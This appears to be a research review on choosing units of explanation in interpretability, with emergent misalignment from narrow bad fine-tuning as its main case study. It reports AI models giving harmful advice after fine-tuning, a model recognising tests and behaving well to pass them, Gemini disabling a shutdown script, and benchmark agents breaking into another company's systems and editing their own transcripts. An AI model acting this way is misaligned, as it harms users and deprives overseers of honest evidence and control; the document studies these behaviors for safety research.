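A language model could group or summarize the descriptions without predefined categories, but the result would still depend on which differences are treated as important. "Safety evaluation context" and "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" could be grouped together because both express suspicion of a test, or separated because only the second mentions manipulation. Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Nearly every description of the fine-tuned models mentioned the blog-style tone, but the harmful advice mattered more.

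Free text can also work alongside a fixed list, with an SAE supplying the units and a language model only naming them. *Explaining sae features with foreign natural language* reports that a verbalizer often writes a fairly coherent label when given a direction from an SAE's dictionary instead of a whole activation, although nobody knows quite why this works.

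## What does each unit say about the same case, emergent misalignment?

Researchers have tried to explain emergent misalignment with nearly every unit discussed so far, so it is a good case for comparing them. An explanation has to show why training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects in some cases but not others.

### The original experiment

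In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. The "secure" one paired the same requests with sound code. The "educational" one kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Since the educational answers are the same as the insecure ones, the flawed code alone can't explain the broad misalignment.

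To measure the effect, Betley and colleagues asked open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, above 50 for coherence. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 others. The 6% is the fairer estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because those showed interesting behavior.

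### What replications found

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both training runs, and three more met it in one. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites Turner and colleagues' similar finding that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code misaligned only the versions specialized for coding.

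Smaller models are much easier to misalign with bad advice than with code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, at rates between 17% and 35%. Format explains part of the difference between code and advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the same content written as advice and as code, and the code version produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

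### Which questions bring it out

A behavioral description of emergent misalignment is a set of rates, because a single overall rate can hide large differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out items about the subject of the fine-tuning data, since a model trained on bad medical advice is expected to give more of it. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found models with nearly the same rate on the original eight questions but very different rates across the eight behaviors.

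The rate also depends on small cues in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, so an evaluator who used only those questions would have passed it. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

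Activations help predict which new questions will draw misaligned answers, which a list of rates can't do. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how predictable a single prompt is, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how individual questions will score afterwards.

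### The "toxic persona" latent

In June 2025 OpenAI researchers looked for features that might cause the spread. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Their search had four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased.
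2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers in the final comparison.
3. They kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.
4. They read the texts on which those ten were most active.

The strongest latent was #10, numbered for its place in the ranking. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main experiments from every aligned one.

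The latent could also serve as an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the latent was clearly more active, although the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

In their search, Wang and colleagues already knew what the misbehavior was and had prompts that provoked it, advantages that an auditor would lack. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the most relevant ones were still in the top 100, but the researchers would have needed to know the misbehavior to test which latents caused it.

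Latent #10 is also only part of the explanation. Steering GPT-4o with it made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm did. The fine-tuned models had different mixtures of bad behaviors, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixtures.

### Why read it as a character?

Wang and colleagues call #10 a persona feature because of where it is active. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat data, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a role. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comic-book villain. A latent for one trait, such as rudeness, would presumably respond to rude remarks no matter who made them.

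When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models also named a character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". The researchers' explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, is that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character likely to give them, along with that character's other habits. But several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, which is as much a tone as a character.

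If this reading is right, training data that excuses the bad conduct shouldn't shift the model toward malice, because a helpful character is about as likely to produce it as a malicious one. For example, either might write flawed code for a user who wants it for a class. The result of the educational control fits this prediction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it for testing. The models still learned the narrow behavior but became much less misaligned elsewhere. A prompt saying that the assistant's code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors did not, so the effect depends on what the prompt says.

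One of Tan and colleagues' datasets fits the persona account poorly. It contained only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but still caused emergent misalignment. They suggest that the model "perceives" malice in such answers, and the evil-assistant prompt did help here too. Still, few people would have predicted this from the idea of a malicious character. Their account of why inoculation works doesn't strictly need a character either. The prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general.

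### Where the excuse stops working

Dubiński and colleagues later found that an excuse in the training data can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the prompt, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the evil-assistant prompt became misaligned again under harmless system prompts, including "You are a direct, honest assistant."

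*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some prompts bring back the suppressed behavior. The most effective ones produce activations close to those of the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicts their effectiveness better than textual similarity does. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. That keeps the persona account consistent with the results, but an analyst would need to know the contexts as well as the character. Similarity to the training data seems to predict those contexts.

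The prediction failed in a smaller model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets. The insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, where the insecure-code data pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers than the educational data did.

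Nadaf's main experiment nevertheless gives the persona account some of its best causal evidence. He ran the untouched model on the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations defined a small subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

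There are two reasons for caution. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it may have had nothing to generalize. Recklessness is a single trait, so the experiment doesn't show that a whole character is involved.

### Villains who think they are good

A model fine-tuned on bad data can often be harmful and still describe itself as aligned, which we would not expect if fine-tuning installed one coherent bad character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose misaligned at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always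 chose aligned, even though they were also often harmful. For 97% of test questions, at least one of ten answers from the security version was harmful.

The insecure-code version was also shown its own answers, each next to an alternative. It picked its own as the more likely 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The persona account can accommodate this result, since a dishonest villain might do the same, but it doesn't predict which datasets will produce a frank villain and which a dishonest one.

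Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models told to be evil in a system prompt. The fine-tuned models were more harmful on prompts closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. The average for the prompted models was −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But the contrast was absent in one of the four models, Olmo, where the prompted version had nearly the same correlation as the fine-tuned one (−0.66 and −0.65). The comparison also doesn't rule out a character that appears only in some contexts.

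*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to portray different characters. On this view, some of what looks like a new personality is the loss of that ability. Models trained on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character, and their answers to the same question in the same role varied more.

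### What changed in four open models

Vetter and colleagues applied the OpenAI method to four open models but changed the reference, comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field. Changes that come from learning about a field such as medicine should then mostly cancel out.

Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay had become more active, and those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity less active. But most of the latents that changed the most had no apparent connection with alignment, so Vetter and colleagues read the labels and chose 126 promising ones by hand. Steering with 25 of these made an aligned model misaligned. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. In Qwen, the strongest latent did so only 16% of the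 time, less often than fine-tuning.

Steering with randomly chosen latents from the same lists produced almost no misalignment in three of the models, and this control makes the results more convincing. But how much a latent had changed did not predict how well steering with it worked, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

Steering could also reduce misalignment. In a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical data, strengthening a latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misalignment from 23% to under 2%. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the latent that best induced misalignment didn't reliably remove the misalignment. A latent that can make an aligned model misaligned isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning had that effect. The method also tracks only latents already in the dictionary, while a crosscoder might reveal new ones.

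### Tracing the latents to documents

Vetter and colleagues next asked what kind of text the causal latents might have come from. The models' training data is secret, so they ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated a latent. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Training on more such documents did not bring out these characters, though it might have if the models had learned the characters from them. After fine-tuning on human-written documents with the formatting cleaned up, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0% misalignment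 in the same model and setting. The subject matter therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does either the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written text. Wang and colleagues had also found that flawed human-written data barely activated the toxic persona latent.

The ranking shows what activates a latent but not what created it. Changing the pre-training data would be a better test of that. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest: it varied the pre-training text about AI, and all four models still became misaligned after bad fine-tuning. Stories about human villains might matter more than text about AI, but the experiment did not target them.

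### Same task or same topic?

Most studies vary the topic of the bad data but not the task, which is usually giving advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied both in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), fine-tuned a model on bad answers from each of the 12 combinations, and tested each model on all 12.

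Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. Advice and tutoring also transferred strongly to each other, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do. A malicious character would presumably slant a summary as readily as it gives bad advice. Summaries leave less room for harm, and misalignment was more frequent on prompts that left more room, but this doesn't explain why transfer was usually strongest when the training and test tasks matched.

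Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained from scratch on artificial strings. Each task had two valid answers, and they arbitrarily labeled one misaligned. When they trained the model to prefer that answer in one setting, the preference spread mainly to similar tasks. Nothing in this data resembles a character, so at least some of the spread can happen without one.

The task account also has difficulties. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before it became measurably misaligned, so learning the task was not enough to make the misalignment spread. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good data from almost any task realigned the models, whatever task had misaligned them. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to realign a model.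 Some quick repairs may be misleading, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that almost instant realignment was largely due to a difference in the length of the training responses. When the lengths were equal, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### A goal nobody has tested

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as "coherent, goal-directed misbehavior", but nobody seems to have tested whether the misaligned answers serve a goal. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because praising a dictator, suggesting a bank robbery and giving bad medical advice don't obviously bring about the same outcome.

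Researchers could test a misaligned model with the method that Højmark and colleagues used for reward-seeking. They would teach two copies of the model opposite beliefs about which of two ordinary-looking answers harms the user. If the model aims at harm, each copy should choose the answer it believes is harmful. If it has only learned to sound like a villain, the belief should have little effect on which answer it chooses.

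### One direction or several?

If all misaligned models shared one internal direction, a feature or persona account could cover them all. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that directions from models trained on different bad advice were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues also found similar directions across types of bad advice, but not between advice and code. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code.

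Low similarity alone is weak evidence, because quite different vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. Li and colleagues therefore removed each direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%, so the two are not interchangeable, at least in this model.

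Other results suggest that misaligned models have something in common. Latent #10 became more active in GPT-4o whether the bad training data was code or advice. In preliminary tests by Weckauff and colleagues, probes for harmful behavior trained on one fine-tuned model worked on the others. Misaligned models could share a feature that a probe can detect, even if different mechanisms produce their answers. However, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that directions transfer asymmetrically among four model families.

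### The units side by side

| Unit | What it predicted | What it let researchers change | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Rates on prompts like those tested, but not on prompts with cues from training | Only which prompts to test | Why a narrow lesson spreads |
| Feature | Which GPT-4o fine-tunes were misaligned, sometimes before their answers showed it | Misalignment, in both directions, by steering | Why no single latent matches a model's mixture of bad behaviors |
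| Persona | Less spread when the data excuses the conduct, which held on standard questions in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen2.5-14B | The spread, by inoculation prompts | Why some harmful models describe themselves as aligned |
| Difference | Which latents were worth testing, but not which would have the largest effect | Misalignment in four open models, in both directions | Which pre-training documents, if any, created the latents |
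| Task | More spread to the same task than to the same topic | Where misalignment spreads, by the choice of training task | Why good data from almost any task repairs the model |
| Goal | Nothing that anyone has tested | Nothing so far | Whether the misaligned answers serve any outcome |

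## Is there one right unit, or does it depend on the question?

No single unit explained emergent misalignment. Some researchers would conclude that the field hasn't found the network's real parts yet, and that a proper explanation isn't possible until it does. Others doubt that one unit will ever suit every purpose, so they use whichever one helps with the problem at hand.

### Parts that are there anyway

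Researchers who train sparse autoencoders often hold a version of the first view, and they build a second network to find the model's real features. Cammarata thinks the second network is mostly unnecessary, because the original network's own mechanisms are already its legible building blocks. Researchers could study those mechanisms directly by looking at neurons and circuits, following data through them, and having AI agents run many experiments to test explanations, rather than trying to extract every feature on a hypothesized list. The two camps disagree about where the parts are, but both think the parts don't depend on the question being asked.

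If there is one right unit, researchers could combine findings from different studies. A part that one team found while studying refusal would be the same part that another team found while studying translation. Analysts might also find dangerous behavior that they had no reason to look for.

It is hard to say what counts as one part, though. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the output, which is to make the word "John" more likely. Cammarata gives a similar example, a neuron for the Titanic whose apparently unrelated jobs often turned out to be detecting that "boat" comes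 next. Cammarata thinks the exact number of single-job neurons matters little compared with why several things share a neuron.

The right unit may also differ between parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. If so, neurons might be the right units for describing what a layer computes, and directions for describing what it passes on. Even if every neuron were perfectly clean, an explanation would still have to cover many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 open models and finds that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions almost unchanged.

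The same problem is harder for circuits, because nothing in the architecture marks where one ends. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) at first treated this as a detail to settle later, but came to see it as the main source of confusion. The essay suggests looking for components that training tends to keep or discard together. Circuit boundaries would then not depend on an analyst's choice, but so far the method is only an outline.

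### Starting from the problem

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team stopped. The team now starts with a safety problem that matters, finds a "proxy task" that measures progress on it in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

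Their experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, partly on reducing reconstruction error, but found it hard to say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to be before a dictionary could be trusted. They learned more from practical tests such as detecting harmful requests. They now think that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody expected, but that someone who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. The best unit therefore depends partly on how much the analyst already knows.

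Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models think. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

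These are good reasons not to wait for natural parts, but they aren't evidence that natural parts don't exist. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time, and they don't want everyone to abandon it.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that once researchers compare every method with simple alternatives that ignore the model's internals, the pragmatic approach will select for methods that improve a score, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them.

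Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Examples include the challenge in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and checking any surprising prediction that follows from an explanation. This answers only part of the worry, because choosing a task in advance means deciding what to explain, and a unit then gets little credit for revealing something nobody had identified. For exploratory work, Nanda and colleagues therefore let researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time and choose the task afterwards.

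### Choosing where to intervene

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice of unit in causal terms. A mediator is anything between a model's input and output that carries some of the input's influence on the output. If a model refuses a request that mentions an ethnic group, it may have done so because it represented the request as toxic, or merely because the group was mentioned. A model that refuses for the first reason would be much more likely to generalize well.

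To find out, researchers change a candidate mediator $z$ from its normal value $z_1$ to another value $z_2$ and compute the indirect effect on some measure $m$ of the output:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Suppose the model normally refuses with probability 0.9. If we set its representation of toxicity to the value from a harmless request and the probability falls to 0.2, the indirect effect is 0.7. If changing its representation of the group lowers the probability only to 0.85, that effect is 0.05, and toxicity is the better explanation.

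Almost any part of a network can serve as $z$, so Mueller and colleagues compare the candidates by how fine they are, how many there are to search, and whether they belong to the model or have to be learned separately. A model has few layers, so researchers can test them all, but knowing that a layer matters explains little. Neurons and attention heads are also easy to list, but a single one may do several things. Directions often correspond better to human concepts, but there are infinitely many, and finding a good one takes labeled data or another trained network, which can introduce errors of its own.

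Their recommendations follow from the purpose:

- To explain a behavior without a hypothesis about how the model produces it, start with fine-grained units found without labels, such as SAE latents.
- To test a specific hypothesis about the steps, search for the subspace that holds each hypothesized variable.
- To find out where something happens, perhaps in order to edit it, layers, heads or neurons may be enough.

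Mueller and colleagues also expect researchers to find better mediators. Models represent the days of the week in a circle, for example, which no single direction can capture.

The description of a part can also depend on the question. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) keep a record for each component of a small network, with one field for the concepts associated with it and another for related components. When they searched for attention heads in GPT-2, the rankings based on the two fields were slightly negatively correlated, and the best results required both fields.

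In this framework, the analyst chooses the mediator for practical reasons, but the choice is not arbitrary, because the size of the mediator's effect is a fact about the model.

### Levels of explanation

Neuroscientists had a similar argument long before language models. In 1982 David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The first covers what the system computes and why, the second covers the representations and steps it uses, and the third covers how physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices because that is what a shop needs. It can do this in decimal or binary, and with gears or transistors. Someone who knew every gear might still not know why the machine adds instead of multiplying.

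Goals and tasks belong roughly to the first level, and features and circuits to the second. Personas are harder to place, because the word can describe behavior or its cause. Still, Marr's distinction removes some apparent conflicts. "It wants the grader's approval" and "these heads copy the name" can both be true, since they answer different questions. But explanations at the two levels do constrain each other. For example, an account of a model's goal must be wrong if nothing inside the model could produce the behavior that the account predicts.

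Carl Craver and other philosophers of science add that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Slightly different parts matter for each, so we can't identify the parts of the heart's mechanism without specifying which phenomenon we want to explain.

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how easily this goes wrong by simulating a simple computer chip running three video games and disabling its transistors one at a time. Disabling some of them stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though each of those transistors does a small general job that the game could not run without. The "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M may have got its label in much the same way.

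The chip also suggests how both sides of the dispute could be partly right. Transistors are natural parts whatever game is running, and an engineer should want a list of them. But explaining Donkey Kong also requires an account of how the program uses them. Similarly, an analyst with a complete set of clean neurons or features would still need to work out how the language model uses them.

### Should the categories change?

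If the model's parts don't match a human category, one could conclude that the category is wrong. Neuroscientists disagree about when to draw that conclusion. After brain surgery in 1953, the patient known as H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. Yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had practiced. Findings like this led psychologists to divide memory into several kinds. Some researchers, including Russell Poldrack, have argued that brain data should help revise the whole list of mental categories.

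Others reply that a category can be useful without corresponding to a single underlying thing. Jerry Fodor's example was money. Coins, notes and bank balances have no interesting physical property in common, but economists can still make true generalizations about money.

Both lessons apply to deception, which may cover several internal processes. A developer deciding whether to release a model should still treat deception as one category, because a false statement can mislead a user whatever process produced it. An engineer building a detector might do better to split the category and train a probe for each kind of deception.

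### Translating one level into another

A persona and a list of features would be two descriptions of one thing if researchers could translate between them and the translation still held when they changed the model's activations. Mueller and colleagues describe methods that test this for simple algorithms. Suppose someone thinks a model adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. Researchers run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then take the part of the activations that should hold 4 + 5 in the second run and copy it into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 12, which is 9 + 3. If it still answers 6, the hypothesis is wrong or the researchers copied the wrong part.

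No one has done this for a whole persona. OpenAI researchers took a step toward it by collecting 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers that one model had given to the same prompts. They ranked latents by how much more each contributed to the misaligned answers. Many of the top 100 were close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "satan". Because the model and the prompt were the same within each pair, neither can explain the difference. But a translation would also have to specify how the latents combine to produce the persona's mixture of traits. Adding them may not be enough, since some pairs of trait vectors weaken each other.

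Deriving a behavior from a goal also requires premises about what the model believes and can do. The reward-seeking experiments on o3 come closest to succeeding. A model that seeks the grader's approval and believes the grader rewards honesty should keep its promise. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise.

When such a derivation fails, something in the description is wrong, but the failure doesn't show what. The attack by Claude Mythos 5, for example, has several possible explanations, and each calls for a different experiment.

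Sometimes the fault lies only in the wording. Mueller and colleagues recount how researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello first assumed that it kept track of black and white pieces. It turned out to represent "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", and to switch between them every turn. In a simplified version, a piece adds $d$ to the activation when it belongs to the player about to move and $-d$ when it belongs to the opponent. A black piece then adds $d$ on Black's turns and $-d$ on White's, which averages to

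$$\tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}(-d) = 0.$$

An analyst looking for a constant "black" direction would find nothing and might conclude that the model doesn't represent the board. Relabeling the pieces "mine" and "theirs" would reveal that it does. Failing to find a concept under one set of labels is therefore a reason to try others before deciding that the model lacks it.

### Which unit for which job?

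A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs rates of specific behaviors, because safety policies concern behaviors. It also needs some assurance that the tests measure them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering. The 8% is best treated as a warning, because the steering removed only part of the awareness and the steered model differed slightly from the one users would get. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 later used text descriptions of activations for a similar purpose.

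Investigating an incident means finding the cause of one episode, and the simplest methods are sometimes enough. Nanda and colleagues studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems came first. Once the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't need access to its internals. Clarifying the facts did not stop Mythos 5 in the same way, so a similar investigation of that model had to go further.

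An agent may also be able to alter the written reasoning that investigators use as evidence. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in making small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and its 91-page report does not mention activations or interpretability. Henry concludes that investigators need to see inside models, but concedes that the tools for doing so in long episodes like this one are immature. At a minimum, a developer could preserve the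 model so that investigators can rerun it.

To compare two versions of a model, the unit has to mean the same thing in both. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers may have to relearn directions after substantial fine-tuning, and it can then be unclear whether the model changed or the dictionary of directions did. Neurons and attention heads stay in the same positions, so they are convenient for checking whether an update disturbed a known mechanism. In one study, the same components kept track of objects before and after fine-tuning. Answers are a better unit for a product team that wants to know what users will notice. Researchers compared answers to discover that Gemini had started using tables more.

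Forecasting demands the most from an explanation, because nobody can sample a system's behavior in a setting that doesn't exist yet. A hospital that plans to let an agent order medicines would want an ability profile to estimate what the agent can do, and an account of its goals and beliefs to estimate what it will try to do. Ability profiles have already helped researchers predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks. No one has tested predictions based on goals across a similar range of settings, so the hospital would have to treat "it wants to help patients" as a hypothesis and test it in simulated wards before letting the agent order medicines.
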